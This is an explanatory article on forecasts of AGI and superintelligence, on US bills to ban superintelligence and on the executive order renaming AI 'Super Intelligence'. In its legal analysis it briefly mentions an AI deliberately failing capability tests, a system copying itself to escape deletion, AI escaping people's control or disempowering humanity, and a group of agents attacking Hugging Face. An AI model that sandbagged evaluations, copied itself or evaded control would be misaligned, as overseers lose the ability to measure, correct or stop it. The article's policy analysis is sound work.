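The last row comes from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the fourth round. AI Impacts asked those questions in December 2024 and published the answers in September 2026, so the date of 2042 does not reflect the progress in between. About 10% of the invited researchers replied, and the analysis used 1,580 responses. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts sampled from. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of a possible bias in the other direction, since such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field.

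### Why the two dates differ

The gap is surprising because occupations consist of tasks. If machines can do every task, they can presumably do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Respondents were assigned to the two questions at random, so differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the gap.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap. If both questions describe the same event, the gap is a framing effect, a change in the answers caused only by how the question is asked. The 2024 preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* used that term for the gap in a section heading, but the 2025 journal version refers only to "differences" and notes that the two questions also came with different instructions.

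The group that considered tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, while the others could allow for wars or bans. This difference probably explains only part of the gap. The survey's forecast for tasks reaches 80% in 2110, so for disruption alone to move the 50% date that far, respondents would have to think there was a 37.5% chance that something would stop AI permanently, since 62.5% of 80% is 50%.

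Before answering, the group that considered occupations estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. These questions would have reminded them of hard cases. Suppose there are twenty very hard tasks and machines have a 90% chance of mastering each by 2047. If the chances are independent, the chance of mastering all twenty is only 12%. When asked about "every task", a respondent who pictures a typical task may answer 90%, while one who has just been thinking about surgeons may answer closer to 12%. If this explains the difference, the later date reflects more careful thought.

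In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz considers whether respondents expected people to bar AI from at least one job. Respondents who expected this would have been forecasting a different event and ignoring the instruction to disregard adoption. AI Impacts could test several of these explanations by asking about occupations without the warm-up questions and with the same assumption about science.

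Readers mostly see the earlier date, which is the one for tasks. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) checked twenty articles that cited the survey. Seven gave a date for at least one of the two milestones, and of those, six gave only the date for tasks and none gave only the date for occupations. He recommends pooling the answers to both questions, which puts the 50% date at 2073. Pooling would prevent articles from quoting only the earlier date, but if the two questions describe different events, 2073 is not a forecast of either.

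The survey's closest question to superintelligence was about what would follow high-level machine intelligence. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans in all professions within two years of that milestone, and a 60% chance within thirty years.

### Metaculus's tests

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, replaces the general idea with a list of tests. Its question about the first "weakly general" AI originally had a grander title, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. One system has to do four things:

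- pass a Turing test, a conversation in which judges try to tell a machine from a person, at the standard of a contest called the Loebner Silver Prize;
- score at least 90% on a test of common sense in reading, the Winograd Schema Challenge;
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, using images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
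- explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be "unified", so developers can't simply combine four specialised programs. For example, it should be able to explain its reasoning on an exam problem. Drexler's collection of services might do everything on the list and still not count. If people disagree about whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts vote. The official date is the day somebody publicly describes the system's abilities, even if it had them months earlier.

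These rules settle most of the five questions and usually identify a single first system, but they may not measure what people care about. For example, a model trained on much of the web could fail because it had seen more than ten SAT exams, however good it is at mathematics. In July 2026, when AI could already solve problems meant for top mathematicians, the forecast date was still more than a year away. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* gave a median of September 3, 2027 that month, while a list of Metaculus questions gave August 2028 for the same question.

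The median forecast for a harder question, about the "first general AI system", was October 2032. That question also requires a unified system, but the clause Matuschak quotes in his online notes mentions assembling a physical model, which software would need some kind of robot to do. Slow progress in robotics could therefore delay this milestone even if AI had already surpassed every scientist.

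Metaculus user casens (2021) asked, in *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, how long the first superintelligent AI would take to follow a weak AGI. In November 2024 the median forecast was 42.2 months, and the middle half of the forecast ranged from one year to almost twelve years. By October 2025 the median had fallen to 32.6 months.

In October 2025, forecasters expected weakly general AI in September 2027. Adding 32.6 months puts superintelligence in the middle of 2030, more than two years before the October 2032 date for the "first general AI system". These forecasts don't necessarily contradict each other, because different people answered each question and a superintelligence may not need a robot. Adding medians is also inexact. When there is a small chance of a very long delay, the median for the whole period is usually later than the sum of the medians.

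Forecasters also distinguish a superintelligent oracle, an AI that answers questions, from a general superintelligence. In February 2025, Metaculus' *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2020) had a median forecast of 19.1 months from weak AGI to the oracle. Forecasters on Haifisch's question, *Will an oracle superintelligence be developed before a general superintelligence?*, gave a 77% chance that the oracle would come first. If they are right, "the first superintelligence" could mean either of two systems, perhaps developed years apart.

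### From automated coder to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit that published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, divides the route to superintelligence into stages. The first is an automated coder, an AI that can do all the programming at an AI company. The second is an AI that can replace the company's best researchers, and the third is one that far outperforms them. The last is superintelligence, an AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

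The first three stages concern only AI research, while the last covers every field, as in Good's argument. Reaching the last stage therefore depends on AI researchers, human or artificial, turning their skill in AI research into skill in every other field.

Stages also help forecasters find out why they disagree. Suppose two people expect an automated coder at the start of 2029. One thinks each of the three remaining stages will take six months, and the other thinks each will take three years. The first expects superintelligence in mid-2030 and the second at the start of 2038. They agree about when the automated coder will arrive and what superintelligence is, but disagree about how fast AI will improve once it does the research.

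Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the project expected AI companies to build AI smarter than people, probably within one to ten years. The project's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, also asked roughly 100 people, some 40% of them from leading AI companies, how long a lead the first company to automate all its AI research would have over its rivals. The typical answer was about three months.

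Even the first stage is hard to date. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that by November 2026, Claude had written more than 90% of the code that Anthropic was adding to its codebase. That doesn't make Claude an automated coder, because the remaining code may be the hardest to write and people may still decide what Claude's code should do. The paper describes six levels of automation, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Anthropic estimates that AI at least "collaborates" in over 90% of its AI research and development. At the next level, where Claude leads the work, the company's estimate was 26% in August. Whether a forecast that AI would do most of the work by 2026 was right therefore depends on whether collaborating is enough or AI has to lead.

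*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) says people should take seriously the possibility of full automation within a few years. It also notes that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

### Forecasting what experts will say

The Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel when most panellists will agree that AGI exists, so that it doesn't have to decide this itself. It defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In the April and May 2026 survey, the median panellist gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100. Assuming they do, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction.

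The assumption makes the forecast date earlier. If the chance before 2100 is 80%, and half of that probability falls before 2050, the chance by 2050 is about 40%. A headline saying "experts expect AGI by 2050" would overstate their confidence.

Anyone can count a vote, even if the definition is vague, but panellists must then forecast one another's opinions as well as the technology. An expert who believes AGI already exists could still give a late date because she expects her colleagues to resist the idea.

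Such forecasts are also easy to misreport. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, the average expert thought that 23% of panellists would choose a "rapid progress" scenario as the best match for AI in 2030. A report had presented this as a 23% probability of the scenario, and the institute later corrected it. The two can be very different, since someone certain that exactly 23 of 100 panellists would choose the scenario would put the probability of a majority choosing it at zero.

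### Different events or real disagreement?

The choice of event can change a forecast date by about a decade, even for a single forecaster. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives a 50% chance by 2034 of AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives only a 50% chance that AI will actually be doing half of those jobs within ten years after that.

For groups, the best evidence is the AI Impacts survey, because random assignment made the two groups comparable. Adamczewski lists the raw answers of respondents who said how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance:

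| Question | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 7 years | 20 years | 50 years |
| Every occupation | 20 years | 70 years | 200 years |

Changing the question multiplies the median by 3.5. Within each question, the 85th-percentile answer is about seven or ten times the 15th-percentile one. A rough calculation can compare the two effects if the logarithms of the answers follow a bell curve and each question counts equally. The variance between the questions is then about 0.39 and the average variance within them about 1.07, so the share that comes from changing the question is

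0.39 / (0.39 + 1.07) ≈ 27%

The other 73% comes from differences between people who answered the same question. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom also found large differences of this kind in an older survey, run in 2012 and 2013. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that the median 50% dates of the survey's four groups of respondents fell between 2040 and 2050. The standard deviations within the groups, however, ranged from 110 to 200 years, partly because a few people chose extremely late dates.

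But two people can read "every task" differently. One may include comforting a dying patient while the other thinks only of office work, so the 73% is not all disagreement about one event. The instructions and the earlier questions differed too, so the difference between tasks and occupations does not account for all of the 27%.

Some of the spread comes from how the question is worded, rather than from the event or respondents' beliefs about it. AI Impacts asked half its respondents for the year in which an event would reach a given probability, and the other half for its probability by a given year. Both groups saw the same definition of high-level machine intelligence, but the first group's answers put a 50% chance 17 years away and the second group's put it 34 years away. Adamczewski notes that one might therefore call expert opinion on the question "undefined or unstable".

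People can also disagree about whether a defined event has already happened. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a poll of 103 researchers in October 2026 that defined AGI as a system at least as good as a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones it was not trained for. About 22% said that AGI already existed, and another 24% expected it within two years. About 6%, or about six people, said that superintelligence, defined as far better than the best human experts across a wide range of fields, already existed. Waiting for better technology won't settle this kind of disagreement, because everyone can already examine the same systems.

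On Metaculus, part of the spread clearly comes from the choice of event. Besides its dates for general AI, Metaculus had a median of May 2040 for "transformative AI", according to a February 2026 copy of the page on Longterm Wiki. But only 169 people had answered that question, compared with about 1,700 for weakly general AI a few months earlier, so the two groups of forecasters may also have differed. The Forecasting Research Institute's date of 2050 is over twenty years later than Metaculus's date for weakly general AI, but the institute set a much higher bar and asked different people. Unless one group answers both questions, nobody can say how much each difference contributes to the gap.

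The dates that company leaders give in interviews are even harder to compare. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane list predictions for AGI that range from 2026–2027 (Dario Amodei) to 2040–2050 or later (Yann LeCun), but the predictions do not share a definition of AGI. The two men might disagree about how fast AI will improve, or LeCun might require more of a system before calling it AGI. To find out, someone would have to ask both men when they expect an AI to pass each test on the same list.

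## Proposals to ban superintelligence

Legislators who want to ban superintelligence have to define it more precisely than forecasters do, because a developer needs to know whether the law forbids a system before training it. Forecasters can leave a question open while people argue about whether superintelligence has arrived.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published a Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to last at least until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and there is "strong public buy-in". One signatory stressed in Asia Times that this means a ban, not a temporary pause like the one an open letter had requested in 2023. That letter asked laboratories to pause training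 of anything "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. It used an existing model to define its limit, whereas the Statement concerns something nobody had built.

More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, signed a call to ban superintelligence, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, as a signatory.

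The call does not define superintelligence, but its preamble mentions the companies' goal of AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". That gives a rough idea of the tasks and the margin, but "all humans" could mean each person separately or humanity working together. According to the encyclopedia article *Superintelligence ban*, opponents argue that a ban would be hard to define and enforce because no precise threshold separates advanced AGI from superintelligence.

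The Statement's loose wording may suit its purpose, which the organisers' preamble describes as creating common knowledge of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. People can demand clean rivers before anyone has set a limit for each chemical, and supporters as different as Hinton and Bannon might never have agreed on a numerical threshold. But the loose wording also lets a company endorse the Statement and keep developing new models, by saying that the next one will fall short of superintelligence.

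The conditions for lifting the ban are just as vague. The organisers cited polling that showed 64% support for their position and 5% for the status quo, but they have not said what level of public support for superintelligence would count as "strong". Scientific and public support are both necessary for lifting the ban, but the wording does not make them sufficient, so a government could keep the ban even with both.

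The conditions also treat superintelligence as one thing that is either safe or not. Scientists might agree that people could control one design but not another. Drug regulators handle the same problem by approving drugs one at a time. Any early consensus would have to rest on tests of weaker systems, and Yudkowsky doubts that the lessons would apply to stronger ones.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

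Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, want to enact such a ban. They announced their bill on September 3, 2026, the day OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, and introduced it on September 23. It did not yet have a number, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* gives September 3 as the date of introduction, but the press release from Sanders's office that day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, calls the legislation "forthcoming".

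The bill would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit plans before development and get approval before releasing a system to the public. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution.

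Accounts of what the bill bans differ. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar released with the announcement, uses the broadest wording. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints their press release for the bill's introduction. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) carries the account by the Associated Press, which received the bill before other news organisations. Casar gave another version in Grabien's clip *Dem Rep. Casar*.

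| Account | How capable the AI is | What it could do to people |
|---|---|---|
| Summary, September 3 | Matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of domains or tasks, or someone could easily modify it to do so | Plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity |
| Press release, September 23 | Exceeds humans across most domains | Destroy or disempower humanity |
| Associated Press, September 23 | Exceeds human cognitive ability | Plan and execute the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |
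| Casar's spoken version | Not stated | Escape people's ability to control it or turn it off |

In the first three versions, an AI needs to meet only one of the two descriptions to be illegal. Roll Call and both accounts from the day of introduction use "exceeds", so under the bill as introduced, an AI probably has to outperform humans, not just match them, to meet the definition. The sponsors may have narrowed the definition in the three weeks after the announcement. But these are all summaries, and a court would apply the statutory text, where a phrase such as "can easily be modified" could change the outcome of a case.

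The sponsors also can't rely on the ordinary meaning of "superintelligence", because that same month the president ordered officials to use "Super Intelligence" for AI in general.

Several employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but called for "a more measured approach". Casar acknowledged that some people oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek such an agreement.

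Congress has not passed the bill. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills in September (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Democrats then won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate in the November elections (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Sanders and Casar had said the ban should be a top priority if their side won both chambers (Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*).

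Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce this one if it doesn't pass by early January. Trump, who told the United Nations that "we will only encourage superintelligence", could veto it. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes, so Democrats would need Republican votes even if they were unanimous. Some Democrats are also working on milder measures. Representative Lori Trahan, for example, is reworking a bill to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

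### Would current systems be illegal?

No version of the definition specifies which humans an AI has to match or exceed. The answer for a system such as Astra, which is excellent at mathematics and hacking but weaker elsewhere, depends on whom a court chose and on which wording it applied:

| Wording | Compared with a median adult | Compared with the best expert in each domain |
|---|---|---|
| Matches or exceeds across a broad range | Very probably illegal | Arguable |
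| Exceeds across most domains | Depends on the list of domains | Probably legal |

The ban would cover a system that OpenAI began releasing the day the sponsors announced the ban, if it is read as broadly as possible, but no company has yet built a system that the narrowest reading would cover.

If a ban's definition refers to "most" domains, its scope depends on how the domains are listed. An AI might be legal if a court treated mathematics as one domain, but illegal if the court counted each branch separately.

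The definitions don't require any particular margin either. An AI that was one percent better than people at most things would exceed them, although few writers would call it superintelligent. Including AI that can only "match" people also makes a ban on superintelligence a ban on AGI. A person could therefore consistently sign the 2025 Statement, which concerns AI that significantly outperforms everyone, but oppose the bill because human-level AI might help cure diseases. Casar hopes for medical breakthroughs from AI and says the bill would not pause all AI.

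The phrase about easy modification prevents a company from training a model to refuse a few kinds of work and then claiming that the model is no longer ahead in most domains. But the phrase also covers abilities that nobody has discovered yet. If the two settings that tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's test score had put it over a legal limit, the model would have been illegal from the day its training finished, though nobody at the company would have known.

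It also isn't clear who has to find the modification easy. A change that takes an OpenAI engineer an afternoon may be beyond a hobbyist. But if a company publishes a model's weights, only one person has to work out the change and share it.

### Capability to disempower humanity

The part of the definition about disempowering humanity doesn't depend on a list of domains, so a program that could only break into computers might meet it. Such a program wouldn't be superintelligent under any of the definitions from Good's to Google DeepMind's. Covering narrow systems makes sense if the aim is to prevent a catastrophe, since one of them could cause it.

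The definitions in the summary and the press release may cover different software. Software that only designed a microbe for someone else to release, as in Sotos's example, could not "plan and execute" anything, so it might fall outside the summary's definition. A court could still decide that it has "sufficient capabilities to destroy" humanity, the wording in the press release. The summary also counts "undermining" the US government as a form of disempowerment, while the press release mentions only overthrowing it. A program that spread false information about polling places might undermine a government without being especially intelligent.

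An AI's power to disempower humanity depends partly on the world's defences, so a system that had been legal for years could become illegal if governments neglected computer security. Its owner could then face prison because of a government failure, and might reasonably object that this is unfair.

It is also unclear how a ban would apply to a group of AIs. The summary refers to "AI systems" that could disempower humanity, but the press release refers to "an AI". A large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face together. If a similar group could overthrow a government, its owner would prefer the singular wording and could argue that no single agent was capable of this. A prosecutor would answer that the group counts as one AI because its members could do together what none could do alone.

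Casar's spoken version is the easiest to understand, but it would make a poor law because it depends on whether people can switch the system off. It could cover a simple computer virus that has spread to a million machines, even though the virus has little or no intelligence. It would also allow an AI that surpassed every scientist, as long as its owner could still switch it off.

### Who could measure this in time?

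Because the ban covers development, a developer that waited to test a finished system might find it had already broken the law. It would have to predict the result beforehand, perhaps by training smaller models and extrapolating. Suppose the legal limit is a score of 50 on some test, and the developer's prediction errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. A model with a predicted score of 45 has a 16% chance of exceeding the limit. To reduce the chance to about 2%, the developer has to aim for 40. The threat of a 20-year sentence would therefore keep cautious companies well below the limit, though reckless ones might risk exceeding it.

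Developers could also test a model repeatedly during training and stop before it reached the limit. This would work if the limit were a score on a fixed set of tasks and the model improved gradually. It would work much less well if the limit were the ability to disempower humanity, because nobody can run the full test. Testers can stage a simulated attack on a computer network, but they have to estimate what success implies about the real world. A capable AI might also fail the tests on purpose.

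The summary compares the bill's prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Inspectors can look for a nuclear programme long before there is a bomb, because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make. The bill's closest equivalent is a list of "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

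Testers could look for these abilities before a system met either part of the main definition, but all three need limits on what counts. A poker program deceives people when it bluffs, and a coding agent that rewrites its own instructions is arguably modifying its functions. Even a good chemistry textbook helps somewhat with chemical weapons, so testers have to determine how much more help the AI gives.

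Casar also said that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, and the press release says it would halt AI that can "develop new AI instead of humans". Claude leads part of Anthropic's AI research under human supervision. Whether that counts as developing AI "instead of humans" depends on how much human supervision the phrase allows.

The new department would also supervise the destruction of artificial superintelligence, so the sponsors evidently expect that someone might build one despite the ban. Deleting a model that exists only on a laboratory's computers is simple, but it would be much harder to destroy a system that could overthrow a government and had already copied itself elsewhere. The department would have to find such a system early, perhaps before anyone could prove that it met the definition.

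### Limits on computing power

Computing power is easier to measure than ability. Training a model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, and a developer can work out the total before starting. Take 20,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second and spend 40% of that capacity on useful work. Together they do

20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^18 operations a second

They reach 10^25 operations in about two weeks and 10^26 in just under five months. An inspector who knew the number of chips, their speed and the dates could check the developer's figure.

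The European Union's AI Act treats the use of more than 10^25 operations in training as a sign that a general-purpose model may pose systemic risks. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about twice that. A ban on models above this threshold would therefore have covered GPT-4, which hardly anyone would call superintelligent, and would also cover a model that only predicted the weather if its training used enough operations.

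A limit on the computing power used in training would miss a model that reached the same ability with less. If better methods cut the operations required to a third each year, a system that needs 10^26 today will need 10^25 in about two years and 10^24 in about four. Setting the limit ten times lower would therefore gain roughly two years, but would forbid many more harmless models. American officials' export limit on fast computers also became outdated, but raising an export limit frees trade, whereas a limit on AI training would have to keep falling, and companies would object each time.

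A limit on training also does not cover what happens afterwards. The limit would not have changed when OpenAI turned on Sol's two settings, and it would not stop a company from connecting 30,000 agents whose underlying model was below the limit.

Sanders had earlier proposed a moratorium on building new AI data centres, in a draft dated March 24 that cites both the 2023 letter and the Statement in support (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026). Officials can see whether a data centre is being built, and they wouldn't have to decide what counts as superintelligence. But companies could keep training increasingly capable models in their existing data centres, while a hospital group might be unable to build a data centre for reading scans.

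### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill defines superintelligence, but it uses a separate compute threshold to determine which companies would have to take part in a federal testing programme. According to Congress Docket, the bill covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, and companies that break the rules would pay at least $1 million a day.

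The bill's text on congress.wiki directs the programme to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalisation, if it "seems likely to arise". The bill does not ban superintelligence. Legisletter's *S. 2938* paraphrases the bill's definition of superintelligence as AI that can operate autonomously for long periods, match or exceed humans in most domains, and modify itself. The bill went to a Senate committee on September 29, 2025.

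All three requirements have to hold, so this definition is narrower in some ways than Sanders and Casar's. A few invented systems make the differences easier to see:

- The virus designer is a program trained with 10^24 operations that can design a deadly pathogen and do nothing else.
- The oracle, trained with 10^27, answers any question better than every expert, but it can't work on its own or change itself.
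- The wasteful chatbot used 3 × 10^26 operations because its makers used poor methods, and it is worse than a median adult at most things.
- The efficient generalist needed only 5 × 10^25. It surpasses experts in most fields, works alone for weeks and rewrites its own code.

| System | Exceeds humans across most domains | Could disempower humanity | Hawley-Blumenthal definition | Over 10^26 operations |
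|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virus designer | No | Possibly, with a person's help | No | No |
| Oracle | Yes | Possibly, through its advice | Probably not | Yes |
| Wasteful chatbot | No | No | No | Yes |
| Efficient generalist | Yes | Possibly | Yes | No |

A limit of 10^25 would cover the efficient generalist but still not cover the virus designer. The Hawley-Blumenthal definition could also include an AI that is no better than people, because an AI that can work for long periods and modify itself only has to match them in most domains. Whether the definition covers the oracle may depend on how easily someone could connect the oracle to software that lets it act by itself.

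These errors would do more harm under the bill that imposes a criminal ban than under Hawley and Blumenthal's compute limit. The makers of a wasteful chatbot wrongly covered by the compute limit would have to undergo testing, but the makers of a system wrongly covered by the ban could go to prison and their company could be shut down. American courts can also strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to tell what it forbids, and "most domains" would be an obvious phrase to challenge.

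A government could therefore use a low compute limit to decide which systems to test, and forbid only those that fail specified tests, such as tests of whether they can help design weapons. Developers would know the limit in advance, and a harmless model that exceeded it would only have to pass the tests. The virus-designing program would still be a problem, because a limit low enough to cover it would also require testing a great many ordinary programs.

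## Superintelligence as a company goal and as the US government's name for AI

Five announcements by AI companies and their leaders between 2023 and 2025 use the word "superintelligence" to describe different things. A company can announce that it is building superintelligence without defining the word as carefully as a criminal law must, because it faces no criminal penalty if it builds something else.

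### What companies say they are building

In *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), OpenAI announced a team that would spend four years working out how to control AI much smarter than people, using a fifth of the computing power the company had secured so far. OpenAI said it chose "superintelligence" over "AGI" to stress a much higher level of ability. The announcement described a technology that might take the form of many systems, and it did not promise a particular product. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, when Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led it, left the company.

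A month later, Sutskever and two partners founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. In their founding statement, they promised "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". Of the five, this comes closest to a single machine that somebody switches on, although one product can have millions of running copies. The founders at first planned to release nothing until they had finished. In a November 2025 interview, Sutskever gave more weight to releasing AI gradually.

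Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, calls it a superintelligence research company in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) and describes the arrival of superintelligence as gradual. He writes that the takeoff has started, that "the singularity happens bit by bit", and that ChatGPT is in some sense already more powerful than any human who has ever lived. On his account, OpenAI could reach its goal without anyone being able to say when it did so or with which model.

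Mark Zuckerberg's *Personal Superintelligence* (July 2025) promises a superintelligence to every user of Meta's products, perhaps through smart glasses. He contrasts this with companies that would direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work. Meta would then have built one superintelligence or billions, depending on how one counts the copies. Such an assistant could do much of what he describes, such as helping people to create things and be better friends, even if it did not outperform any scientist.

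Microsoft's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (November 2025), by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division, describes a superintelligence that is less broad than Bostrom's definitions require. Suleyman wants AI that stays under human control and tends to specialise, for example in medical diagnosis. A program that diagnosed illness better than any doctor but did nothing else would be superhuman, like AlphaFold, but not superintelligent in the usual sense.

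All four companies could therefore truthfully say they are working on superintelligence, and one could reach its goal while the others were still far from theirs. For example, Meta might be selling its assistant and hospitals might be using Microsoft's diagnostic program years before Safe Superintelligence finished its one product.

In September 2026, the leaders of OpenAI and Meta were still willing to sign a White House accord with "Super Intelligence" in its title. Elon Musk went further and said that his company SpaceXAI would become SpaceXSI (Constantin, 2026, *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order*). He was following the US government, which had just made "super intelligence" its name for AI of every kind.

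### Executive Order 14434

President Trump told the United Nations on September 22, 2026 that the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. A week later he signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports and other documents that are not statutes.

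The order has little legal effect. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), it changes no statute, imposes no obligations on private parties and has no penalties. Agencies can leave their older regulations and contracts as they are. But the order states that the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms, so the firm advises companies to choose their words carefully when they write to an agency.

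Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes the order's definition of "Super Intelligence", which covers whatever technologies and systems existing law calls artificial intelligence. That law, *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*, includes any machine-based system that can pursue objectives set by people and "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Such systems perceive their environment, automatically analyse what they perceive to form models, and use the models to work out options.

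An ordinary spam filter seems to qualify:

1. People give it an objective, which is to keep junk out of the inbox.
2. It perceives a virtual environment, the stream of incoming messages.
3. It forms a model by automatically analysing thousands of messages that people have marked as junk or not.
4. It uses the model to predict whether a new message is junk, and moves the message to a folder.

A filter that only blocks addresses its owner has typed in probably fails at the third step, and so does a simple thermostat. The dividing line is therefore whether a program builds models from data or follows fixed instructions, not how well it performs compared with people.

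The definition doesn't require a system to be better than anyone at anything. Under it, superintelligence arguably arrived in the late 1950s, when Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron learned to sort simple images. That was several years before Good wrote about the first ultraintelligent machine.

An official who wants to discuss a machine more capable than all of humanity now needs another term. The accord that the companies signed on the same day as the order adds a narrower one. It is titled the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but its subtitle is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and Arnold & Porter report that its measures are meant for every company that trains and deploys "frontier models", the most advanced ones. Those companies should monitor their models for dangerous abilities, have internal and external auditors check the monitoring, and put a committee of the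 board in charge. These measures don't apply to a firm that makes only spam filters, although its product counts as super intelligence under the order.

In other official documents the term simply means AI. *SEC And AI* (Alois, 2026) reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, held a roundtable in November on how firms use "SI". In December its chief accountant published a statement on "Responsible Use of Super Intelligence in Financial Reporting", according to Newsroom America's *SEC Chief Accountant Kurt Hohl Addresses Responsible Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The statement discusses modest uses. Para's *SEC'den yapay zeka uyarısı* (2026) mentions accounting research and document review, and reports the chief accountant's view that managers cannot pass responsibility for their accounts to a technology supplier.

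### A new legal definition

The order's definition may be temporary. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days, until about November 28, to send Trump draft legislation that defines "Super Intelligence". He also had to assess whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the legal definition of AI, and propose matching changes to other statutes.

Only Congress can change the definition, but a change could matter much more than the renaming has. Suppose a statute requires every agency to publish a list of the AI systems it uses. If Congress replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" but kept the present definition, the lists would stay the same. If it adopted something like Bostrom's definition, the lists would be empty, and the public would no longer learn which programs decide on benefits or flag tax returns. An intermediate definition,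 such as AI that outperforms the average clerk, would cover some of these programs, and agencies would argue about whether it covered the others.

It is unclear whether Kratsios delivered a draft on time, and the order doesn't specify whether the draft will be public. IBTimes UK's *'The Path To Losing All 50 States'*, published around the end of November, lists the main steps in the renaming up to then, and a draft definition is not among them.

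Mondaq's law-firm summary *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* suggests that a speech Kratsios gave to the UN Security Council will shape the proposal. He spoke about growth, scientific discovery and the dangers of international regulation. These views concern what governments should do with the technology, so they don't help much in deciding which programs the word should cover.

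### Will companies have to use the term?

On November 28, the day the draft was due, Trump criticised a Fox News presenter for saying "artificial intelligence" and wrote that the SEC would soon make "super intelligence" mandatory. IBTimes UK reports that the SEC had not announced a formal change by the next day. The SEC has adopted the term for its own events and statements, but that doesn't require anyone else to use it.

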